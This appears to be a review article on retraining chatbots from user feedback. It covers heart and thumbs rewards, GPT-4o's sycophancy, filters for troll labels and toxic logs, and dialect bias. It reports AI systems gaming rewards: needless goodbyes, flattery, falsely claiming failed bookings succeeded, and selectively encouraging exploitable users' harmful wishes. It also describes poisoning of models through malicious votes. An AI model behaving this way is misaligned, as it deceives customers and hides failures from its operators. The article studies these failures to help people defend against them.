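Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person can send many. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural unit, so it is hard to tell whether users would have noticed the drop.

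The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone with more exclamation marks. Replies stayed about the same length. When a user expressed thanks, the original version wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a version trained on hearts hoped their day would be "filled with joy, love, and positivity". A customer whose parcel has gone missing might find that tone upsetting.

The goodbyes were reward hacking. People often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. In one conversation with the 0.3 version, a user typed gibberish several times and the bot said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The helpfulness reward applied to a separate set of prompts, which may be why it didn't prevent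 the goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, but they had not tried this.

Some of the hearts came from people acting in bad faith. The reward model also gave lower scores to proper refusals, since users seldom hearted them. The team tried removing such data with a lightweight safety classifier, but this made little difference, so they kept the adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Even so, they reported no hostile replies at either weight. This is mild evidence that a few dishonest hearts don't make a bot rude. The evidence would be stronger if the paper gave the number of dishonest hearts, or if the trial had included more angry people. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

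Hearts are ratings of single replies, whereas reward models usually learn from pairs. To test the effect of this difference, the team took a public dataset of pairs, discarded one reply from each and trained on the remaining replies. Accuracy at choosing the better reply fell by only 3%, which suggests that single ratings can work nearly as well in general. However, the labels came from annotators who had compared two replies, so the test doesn't cover cases where users are rating something other than the reply, such as a refund policy.

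### Why Meta stopped rewarding reactions directly

Meta's other paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), covers the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. Trained annotators supplied the main reward by choosing between replies. The team also built models to predict what users would do next, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart or a thumbs-up, or write a comment.

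They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did react to the final answer, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so it favoured flattery.
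- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the reaction by recognising the use.
- The prediction relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little on the latest reply.

These biases probably do different kinds of harm. The first two favour some replies over others, so training on them changes how the bot behaves. A support bot with those biases would ask fewer questions about the problem and compliment the customer more. The last two mostly make the ratings less informative. For example, marking down every possible reply in a billing dispute by about the same amount leaves the highest-reward reply almost unchanged.

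Meta relied too heavily on a reward model when developing version 12. The company tracks a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65% on users' conversations, but version 12 reached 70.7%. On conversations from internal testing, its win rate was only 43.7%. In the live A/B test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used it, barely changed.

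Nie and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting: the model had learned to score well on the reward model in ways that people did not like. They now keep the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%, and treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning. The next three versions followed these limits, and engagement rose again. The limits are based on one failure among eight releases of a social chatbot, so another company would have to find its own.

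It is unclear how much users' reactions contributed to the failure. The team cites version 12 as one reason it stopped using reactions as a direct reward, but the main reward came from annotators, and the paper does not separate the effects of the two. Emoji use also spiked in versions 11 and 12, and the team partly blames it for version 12's poor results. But version 11 raised engagement depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone can't explain the poor results. The team still uses predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation, but only to help rank candidate replies when choosing examples for fine-tuning.

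In a smaller experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, so that it could not reward them, and trained the chatbot for 120 steps. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers conclude that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the practice conversations. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to the cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis. If the researchers are right, a support team that uses old tickets as practice prompts could get curt replies if those tickets are curt, even with an entirely fair reward.

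Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Annotators' choices probably caused most of both changes, since they were the main reward.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward it used to train an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

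In its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had tried to please users by flattering them, but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The anger is the user's. For example, if a customer writes that a delivery firm is ignoring them on purpose, a sycophantic bot might agree that the firm is a disgrace and encourage them to make a scene at the depot. A manager who finds this in the logs may well call it hostile, but the bot was friendly to the customer throughout. Training it on politer customers would not help, because the fault is that it agrees too readily.

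The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes, including others to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, the company said that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

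OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later version is more believable because it names changes that the first left out, but it still does not say how much of the flattery came from ratings. The recovery after OpenAI restored the old model doesn't show this either, because restoring it removed all the changes at once. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs reward, keep everything else the same and compare the two models, and it has not published such a test.

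The failure of the review is better documented. Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company trusted the automatic and A/B tests over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

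OpenAI's A/B test was unlikely to show whether training on thumbs ratings had improved the model, because the company's A/B tests measure those same ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs ratings will flatter them and then score higher in a test that counts those ratings. Meta's heart trial had the same weakness, since hearts were both the reward and the main result. Meta's test of version 12 worked better because it measured how much people used the product, which the reward model did not predict directly.

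OpenAI promised to be willing to block a release over problems of behaviour and personality even when the A/B results are good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to add tests for sycophancy. Hands-on testing is probably the cheapest of these for a company with a support bot. A few experienced agents could spend an afternoon complaining to the new version and noting what it accepts when it shouldn't.

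### Users who are mistaken and users who cheat

A live trial cannot easily show the effect of dishonest ratings, because nobody knows which ratings are dishonest. Researchers have instead used simulated users, whose ratings were all honest in the earliest experiments.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In one setting that resembles customer service, a user asks the bot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give the bot lower ratings when it reported the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. When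 the team filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the false claims stopped, but the bot learned to talk users out of booking.

These users were helpers who rated what they could see. In another setting, users talked to the bot as if to a therapist, and the team made only some of them easy to exploit. Those users rewarded the bot for encouraging their harmful wishes. Even when they made up 2% of all users, the bot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged those wishes, while it continued to give everyone else sensible advice. This result is expected because the response that earns the most reward is determined separately for each kind of message.

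Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy often showed little or no change after this training, and they showed none when 2% of the simulated users were exploitable. A company that ran such tests on its retrained support bot could therefore miss a problem that affects only a small group of customers, such as those who are unusually trusting or upset. However, the simulated users were cruder than real ones, and the team acknowledges that one of its four settings was unrealistic. It found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also old and small by current standards.

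*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a malicious user with ordinary access, who could write prompts and vote on the replies but could not reach the training system. That user's votes changed the model's answers to everyone. It began to state invented facts and false financial news, and wrote insecure code more often, while its scores on a general test hardly changed. The effect appeared with two training methods. These results show that ratings can change what a model states as fact, although companies have tended to think of them as adjusting its style.

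A user who can write any prompt has some control over which replies a model produces, so it is less reassuring that ratings only amplify replies the model already produces. Hillel and colleagues did not try to make the model insulting. False information might be worse for a shop than insults, because an insult would soon bring complaints, while an invented 90-day return period would please customers until they tried to use it. The experiment used small models and simulated logs, so it doesn't show how many votes it would take to shift a large commercial model.

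Ratings from honest users can also shift a shared model in different directions. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, 2026) trained pairs of copies of the same model on simulated ratings, one copy on ratings from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on ratings from a 90% Republican one. They then asked both copies new survey questions on which the parties' supporters disagree. The copies answered 12% to 41% of the questions differently, depending on the model family. Some of this could be random variation, because the team did not train any pairs on identical ratings for comparison. But the average difference was in the expected political direction in all 15 pairs.

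In a smaller test with one run per condition, pooling the ratings reduced disagreement between the copies from 31.9% of questions, when each learned from its own audience, to 3.8%, when both learned from the whole population. By analogy, a supplier that trained a separate bot on each client's customers might end up with a cheerful one for a florist and a defensive one for a debt collector. Pooling would reduce that risk, but it would not protect a small group whose ratings the bot can tell apart from everyone else's, as happened with the 2% in the simulated therapy sessions.

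### When the reward is a resolved case

Fin says it aims to build a bot that learns from every successful resolution. It was resolving 2 million queries a week in March 2026, according to VentureBeat. Only the few users who are pleased enough leave a heart, but every support case has an outcome, including those with angry customers. Angry customers would therefore count for much more in a reward based on resolutions than they did in Meta's trial, so the lack of hostility in that trial is weak evidence of how much influence they would have.

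There is still no obvious reason for such a reward to favour hostile replies. If angry customers usually demand a human, most replies to them will score badly, and rude ones will score no better than polite ones. The replies that score higher will be those that calm customers down or make them go away, which will include both good answers and promises the company can't keep.

The needless goodbyes seem especially likely to carry over to customer service. Intercom's billing definition includes customers who leave without replying, so training on it would reward the bot for ending conversations, much as hearts did, and for not asking "Is there anything else?" A customer whose problem was only half solved might find this brusque even if every sentence was friendly.

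Requiring customers to confirm that the answer helped would remove that incentive, but customers can only confirm what they can see. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment*, using a customer-service benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers. Each night, a small model trained on conversations that a second model had judged successful. The second model based its judgement on what the customer said at the end, without seeing whether the agent had done the task.

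Only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded. It had correctly detected that the customers were thanking the agent, but they could not see the database and did not know that their requests had failed. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, did not get what they asked for, and replied "C'est parfait".

After 30 days, the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. Some of that decline was unrelated to false thanks, since copies trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded also fell, to 13%. This was apparently because most of their examples came from airline cases and they got worse at everything else. The effect of the thanks is clearer in the airline tasks, where the copies trained on true successes completed 35% and the copies trained on thanks completed 2%. There were only three copies of each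 kind.

Even before training, airline customers seemed satisfied after 30% of the failed tasks but only 6% of the successful ones. Part of the reason may be that some airline requests should be refused, and customers making those requests would thank the agent only if it broke the rules and said yes.

Polite feedback also misled training in a simulated online shop. Kongsilp had simulated shoppers react realistically to failure, and some gave up with a warm "thank you so much for trying to help me". An early version of the judging model classified this as praise. Three of five copies of the chatbot learned from such conversations on their first night and almost stopped completing purchases. In both tests the misleading feedback was polite, and an insult would have been a much clearer sign of failure.

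These models are tiny compared with a commercial support bot, and Kongsilp measured completed tasks, not tone. But a larger model would also have trouble with outcomes the customer can't see, because reading the customer's words more carefully can't reveal what the customer doesn't know. Intercom's check on the ratio of assumed to confirmed resolutions would not catch this problem either, because many customers would confirm a resolution after a bot falsely told them a refund was on its way. The company would have to check what happened later, such as whether the money was paid or the customer came back the following week.

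Keeta, the international food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, does not use customer satisfaction as a reward in training. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta trains a support model with 31 billion parameters on the model's own mistakes. An outside model inspects live conversations, checks apparent failures against the evidence, and separates the support model's errors from faults in tools or written procedures. Only the support model's errors go into training, each with a corrected decision at the point where the conversation first went wrong. A customer's anger about a badly written refund procedure would therefore not train the support model to treat its courteous explanation as a mistake.

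Over five rounds, the share of the new model's conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it was replacing. Keeta used customer satisfaction only to compare the two models in live service. The new model's satisfaction score started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and finished 1.7 points above it. So satisfaction can rise without being the reward, though Keeta did not test whether training on ratings would have worked as well.

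Jiang and colleagues also tried preference optimisation on pairs of corrected and mistaken decisions. The model learned to hand customers to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the method Keeta adopted. The corrections came from inspectors rather than customers' ratings, but the result resembles the goodbyes in Meta's trial, where the bot also learned to stop talking to the customer.

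## Tests of filters for hostile and dishonest feedback

Keeta has an outside model inspect its support conversations before using any as training data. A simpler approach is a filter that scores each piece of feedback and discards whatever scores badly. A toxicity filter scores the wording, so it does little about flipped labels, because a troll's thumbs-up contains no words and the reply it praises may be polite. Meta's attempt to clean up its users' heart reactions with a safety classifier barely helped. Finding dishonest ratings requires checking people's labels against one another.

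### Half helpers, half trolls

Tests of these filters began with SafetyMix, a benchmark that Ju and colleagues built in 2022. They took chat messages already correctly labelled as safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and changed some of the labels as trolls would. They then trained a small classifier, with 128 million parameters, on 200 of these messages from about 20 users and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. The error rate gives safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so random guessing would score 50%.

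In the main test, half the users were helpers and the other half were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were false. The error rate rose from 4% to 31%. When every user flipped half of their labels, the error rate reached roughly 50%, which fits the earlier calculation that ratings carry no information at that rate of flipping.

The filters worked without a list of trolls or any trusted labels. They split the training messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and compared its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. They treated any label that contradicted the prediction as suspect. Removing suspect labels individually reduced the error to 19%. The best filter reduced it to 12% by first dropping everything from users who had too many suspect labels, then removing other users' suspect labels. Removing exactly the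 false labels, which is possible only in a simulation, gave an error of 8%. This is still above 4% because less data was left to learn from.

The table lists the error rates for each kind of troll. Crowdworkers wrote the "subtle" messages to fool a classifier, for example by being abusive without swear words.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Messages judged alone | Users and messages judged together | Weighted score | Perfect removal |
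|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Flipped 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Flipped 80% of labels on subtle messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Labelled mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Sent only subtle abuse, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

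Dropping whole users without the second step worked less well, at 23% in the main test. The trolls in that test labelled a fifth of their messages correctly, and this filter removed those labels along with the wrong ones. The best filter caught 83% of the trolls' bad examples in the main test, but these made up only 54% of what it removed.

The weighted score in the table is a gentler way of using a person's record:

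score(x) = αf(x) + (1 − α)g(user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose, g is the average of f over that user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose a user marks a message as safe, the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.4, and α is 0.5. If the user's other messages average 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If they average 0.9, it is 0.65. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would discard the label in the first case and keep it in the second, although the message and the label are the same. With α = 1, the user's other messages would not count, and the filter would discard the label in both cases.

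This method needs a record of each user's past messages to average over. Each user in SafetyMix had about ten labelled messages, but many customers contact a shop only once or twice a year, and someone using an anonymous web chat has no history. The method therefore probably suits a phone company or a bank, which hears from its customers more often, better than a florist.

### When the trolls are subtle

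The important failure is in the last row of the table, where the trolls sent only subtle abuse and marked all of it safe. The error rose from 21% without a filter to between 28% and 38% with the three filters that took users into account. Ju and colleagues point out that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A classifier trained on it can't learn that subtle abuse is unsafe, so the filter treats the trolls' labels as correct and may treat honest labels as wrong. The paper doesn't explain why the filter that dropped whole users produced the highest error, 38%, even though it removed 63% of the bad examples in this test and no good ones.

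Ju and colleagues liken unlabelled logs to this case. Nobody has marked the messages in an old chat log as good or bad, so training on the log treats every message as acceptable, including any trolling. A company that fine-tunes on unlabelled transcripts has the same problem and shouldn't expect a filter trained on those transcripts to find what is wrong with them.

The team therefore used a ready-made safety classifier for their test on real conversations. They applied it to 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Crowdworkers had already sorted these messages into good and poor responses. Poor responses were identified more accurately when the user's other messages were taken into account than when each message was judged alone, at various values of α. The team published this result only as a graph. They did not train a chatbot on the filtered data in either test.

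Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 BlenderBot 3 conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They roughly defined a conversation as hostile if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, and about a quarter met that definition. The team trained a reward model on crowdworkers' judgements and users' feedback, then used it to train a new version of the bot. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the old one, and the new version also gave safer replies in difficult conversations. So a bot can improve even when a large share of the users in its logs are hostile. However, paid crowdworkers did much of the checking, and the comparison tests the whole method, not the filtering alone.

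### Reversing a troll's labels

Users who always mislabel messages are as informative as users who always label them correctly, provided the two can be told apart. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, applied this idea to the same safety messages using latent class analysis, a statistical method of the kind used to adjust for strict and lenient essay graders. Each of 200 messages went to five of 50 simulated users. The method sorted the messages into two groups and estimated how each user tended to label each group, using only the pattern of agreement among users and not the text of the messages.

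Ilagan assumed that the larger group was safe, because the pattern alone cannot show which group is unsafe. The method then recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, a case in which a majority vote would nearly always have been wrong. When the trolls labelled at random, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote. Consistent trolls are easier to correct than random ones because their labels still depend on the truth. In the earlier formula, 1 − 2q is close to −1 for a consistent troll, which can be corrected by changing the sign, but it is zero for someone who answers at random.

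Having several people rate the same reply is difficult in customer service because each reply goes to only one customer. Ilagan himself notes that asking users to check one another's conversations raises privacy concerns.

A newer method does without the overlap. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a reward model and a trust value for each rater at the same time. If t is the rater's trust value and R is the reward, the model predicts that the rater will prefer A to B with probability

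σ(t × (R(A) − R(B)))

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, t becomes positive for reliable raters, moves towards zero for random ones and becomes negative for those who consistently prefer the worse option, so their choices count in reverse. Changing the sign of every t and every R at once would fit the data equally well, so the method can learn everything backwards. It avoids this only if reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, in which case it found the right direction in about 99% of simulated settings. Hosseini and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, where raters compared movements, not on chat.

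Reversing a person's ratings also assumes that they are wrong in the same way about everything. A customer who gives a thumbs-down to every refused refund, however well the bot explains it, may still rate its answers about delivery sensibly. A single trust value would describe that customer poorly, and reversing all their ratings would make the sensible ones wrong.

### Deleting toxic replies or replacing them

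When a company trains a chatbot on replies copied from its logs, the danger is toxic replies rather than false ratings. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much deleting such replies helps. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an older Meta model, on 40,000 exchanges. Of these, 30% had offensive replies taken from Reddit and from earlier research on abusive chat, and the rest were friendly small talk. They then gave the bot opening messages from both kinds of conversation and counted its toxic replies.

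The bot gave toxic replies to 50.8% of messages from toxic conversations, compared with 8.8% when trained on clean data. It gave almost no toxic replies to friendly messages, so a manager who tested such a bot with a few pleasant questions would probably miss the problem.

The team compared three detectors. One asked Llama 2 whether it would be safe to continue the conversation, and the others were moderation services from OpenAI and Google (whose service is called Perspective). For each detector, they tried deleting the flagged exchanges or keeping the first part and replacing the reply. Some replacements used one stock sentence, and others were sympathetic replies that a model wrote for the occasion. The full Optimus method adds a round of direct preference optimisation, in which the bot learns to prefer each replacement to the toxic original. The table gives the share of toxic replies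 that remained:

| Detector | Deleted | Stock reply | Stock reply plus preference training | Tailored reply | Tailored reply plus preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI | 38.0% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Perspective | 29.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 6.2% |

Deletion never came close to the clean figure of 8.8%, probably because it leaves few good examples of how to answer a nasty message. If a detector catches 90% of the 12,000 toxic replies and the team deletes them, 1,200 remain. Nearly all the remaining answers to nasty messages are then toxic, because the rest of the data is small talk. If the team instead replaces the detected replies with 10,800 decent ones, the 1,200 make up only a tenth of the answers to such messages. A real support log would suffer less from deletion because it already contains many courteous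 replies to angry customers.

The stock replies gave the lowest toxicity rates, but they began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", and a bot that answers every angry customer this way is not much use. The tailored replies seem worth their somewhat higher rates, at least with a good detector.

Cheruvu and colleagues also tested less obvious harm, including replies that agree with an abusive statement. They report that Optimus still works when the detector misses 85% of one kind of toxic reply. This was roughly true for two of the three kinds, but not for replies that agreed with abuse, which were the most numerous. When the detector missed 85% of those, 46% of the bot's replies were still toxic, compared with about 60% without any defence. A support bot is also most likely to learn this kind of reply, for instance by joining in when a customer rants about a courier.

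In another test, the team retrained a small chatbot on recent conversations, in which automated attackers posed as ordinary users. Without a defence, it gave toxic replies to 54.8% of toxic messages. An existing filter reduced this to 18.1%, and Optimus to 0.6%. These attackers were abusive whatever anyone said to them, and in this test the toxicity did spread to friendly conversations, with the undefended chatbot giving toxic replies to 13.8% of friendly messages. The classifier used to count toxic replies in the Llama 2 tests missed about 40% of those in a trial set, so the true rates in those tests are probably higher. This should affect all the methods similarly.

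### What filters remove by mistake

Classifiers wrongly label some customers' ordinary language as hostile. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion detectors on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English, they treated the labels of annotators who speak it as correct. SpanEmo, a popular detector, wrongly reported anger in 25% of calm tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American Vernacular English. Changing the threshold doesn't remove this kind of gap. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model wrongly flagged more African American English at every threshold.

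Human reviewers may have the same bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

Judging users by their record could make dialect bias much worse. A company might drop every user who has more than half of their messages flagged as angry. If SpanEmo's error rates applied and the errors were independent, this rule would drop a user who had sent ten calm messages about 2% of the time if they wrote in general American English, and about 63% of the time if they wrote in African American English. SafetyMix's main filters are less exposed to this bias because they compare labels with predictions. But the version for unlabelled logs uses a safety classifier's score directly, so it would reproduce any bias in the classifier.

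Filters also tend to flag text that describes harm as if it were harmful itself. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) examined the false alarms of a filter for harmful web pages and found that most were pages that reported on harm. In a support log, a filter could make the same mistake with "Your agent called me an idiot", a serious complaint that contains an insult. Filters can also flag good replies. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), a filter that checks a model's replies flagged a safe reply that told the user their statement was inaccurate and rooted in a harmful stereotype. A company that ran such a filter over its target text might delete its best examples of a calm answer to abuse.

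The BlenderBot 3 logs give some idea of how many accurate complaints a filter would cost. Users could mark a reply as off topic, nonsensical or inappropriate, or give it a thumbs-up, and Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a sample of the same replies. The table shows the share they considered bad:

| User's feedback on the reply | Ordinary conversations | Hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
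| None | 15% | 23% |
| Off topic | 61% | 64% |
| Nonsensical | 46% | 52% |
| Inappropriate | 56% | 50% |
| Thumbs-up | 8% | 19% |

Complaints from hostile conversations were about as reliable as complaints from ordinary ones, so the company would have lost complaints of normal quality by discarding the hostile conversations. Praise was less reliable in hostile conversations. A thumbs-up lowered the chance that a reply was bad from 15% to 8% in ordinary conversations, but only from 23% to 19% in hostile ones. This agrees with the finding that users often praise a model for doing something it should have refused. A support team might do well to keep an abusive customer's complaints and give little weight to their praise, but the results may not apply to customer service because people used BlenderBot 3 to chat.

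### Models that have never seen abuse

A bot also needs to recognise abuse to respond to it well, and removing all abuse from its training data can weaken that ability. The 4chan experiment suggested this, since the model trained on some abuse was easier to correct afterwards. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found something similar when they pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of web text. They gave all the models safety training, after which the models complied with almost no harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems. The fine-tuning undid much of the safety training. The model pretrained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%.

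Adding material worked better than removing it. When the team put back the milder unsafe pages, rewritten to explain the risks, the model's obedience to harmful requests fell to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses such requests brought it down to 25.1%, and texts explaining why the requests are harmful brought it down to 20.0%. Such obedience is not the same as rudeness, but both are matters of behaviour more than of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that this distinction explains why filtering works in some areas and fails in others. Filtering can keep a model from learning specialised facts, such as how to make a biological weapon, but rudeness requires none, so a model can learn it from very little text.

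*Alignment Pretraining* compared the effects of removing and adding a different kind of text, discussions of AI. Its filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents for mentioning AI systems or portraying intelligent machines negatively. In a test with two possible actions per question, the model trained on the filtered data chose the bad action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered data, at about 1% of the total, reduced the figure to 9%. Many of these documents show an AI considering a bad action and deciding against it, which a filtered model would not have read about.

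None of this protected the models, including the filtered one, from the later fine-tuning on bad advice. The filter targeted text about AI, so the experiment doesn't show what removing hostile text would have done. Even so, a company that licenses a carefully filtered model still has reason to check its own support logs.

### Keeping the angry customer in the data

Suppose a log contains the message "Third time I've asked, you useless robot", and a human agent replies, "As I have already explained, your parcel left on Monday." If the company deletes the exchange, the bot loses an example of an angry customer and a useful answer. The company can keep both in several ways.

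The loss mask normally covers the customer's message, and the company could extend it to the irritable words in the reply ("As I have already explained") and still train the model on the rest. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried this on a larger scale in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued training Olmo-1B on text that was about 5% toxic Reddit posts, and excluded from the loss the sentences that a classifier labelled toxic or possibly toxic. The model still had to predict the harmless sentences that followed, so training encouraged it to make sense of the toxic ones.

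The masked model generated much less toxic text than a model trained on the same posts without a mask. It also distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones better than that model did, and better than a model that had never seen the posts. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, which suggests that the improvement came from the toxic sentences.

The team also tried penalising the most toxic words instead of ignoring them. This made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, apparently because it had learned to avoid their style as well as the insults. A support bot trained this way might avoid plain, informal language along with rude language.

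In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors while masking the authors' names. This model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% for a model trained without the mask, but fewer of its answers were fully correct (20.8% compared with 28.2%).

A company could also put a special label beside each curt reply during training, so that the model associates curtness with the label, and then leave the label out in live use. Maini and colleagues did this with unsafe web pages and also had the software avoid wording likely to lead to the label. The model complied with about 8% of harmful requests when they added labels during pretraining, but about 30% when they added them only during fine-tuning, which is the stage most companies control. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that a model was markedly safer if the loss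 mask covered the label, so that the model read it but never learned to write it. The reason remains poorly understood, according to the paper.

Rewriting the reply is probably the best choice for this exchange. The customer's message stays unchanged, and the target text becomes something like "I'm sorry you've had to ask again. Your parcel left on Monday." The Optimus results favour rewriting over deletion, although nobody seems to have compared it directly with masking. Masking only avoids teaching the bot to answer badly, while rewriting also teaches it how to answer an angry customer.

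However, a rewrite can improve a reply's tone without correcting its factual errors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted text survives when a model rewrites web pages for training. Rewriting removed crude attacks, such as strings of repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. Similarly, if a chatbot's reply gives the wrong shipping date, a more polite version can still give the wrong date, and only checking the shipping record will catch the error.

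## Tracing a behaviour to its source and reviewing changes

A company has to filter its feedback data before it knows which examples will cause trouble. If the bot picks up an odd habit anyway, developers have to trace it to its cause. OpenAI's published account of one such search, which concerned goblins, is unusually detailed.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1. Users had complained in November 2025 that the new model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

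Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for one called Nerdy included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

A playful prompt could explain some of this, but not why "goblin" kept becoming more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to replies with the creature words. OpenAI had created this reward itself rather than deriving it from customers, and users' complaints helped to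 expose the habit.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins also spread to ordinary replies, which the formula for ratings does not predict. OpenAI tracked both kinds of reply during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if goblins appeared in one Nerdy reply in 100 and one ordinary reply in 10,000, tripling both rates would still leave them rare in ordinary replies.

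OpenAI reuses some of its models' replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which probably made the behaviour worse. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as some of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but a simple word filter could not have distinguished them from the rest.

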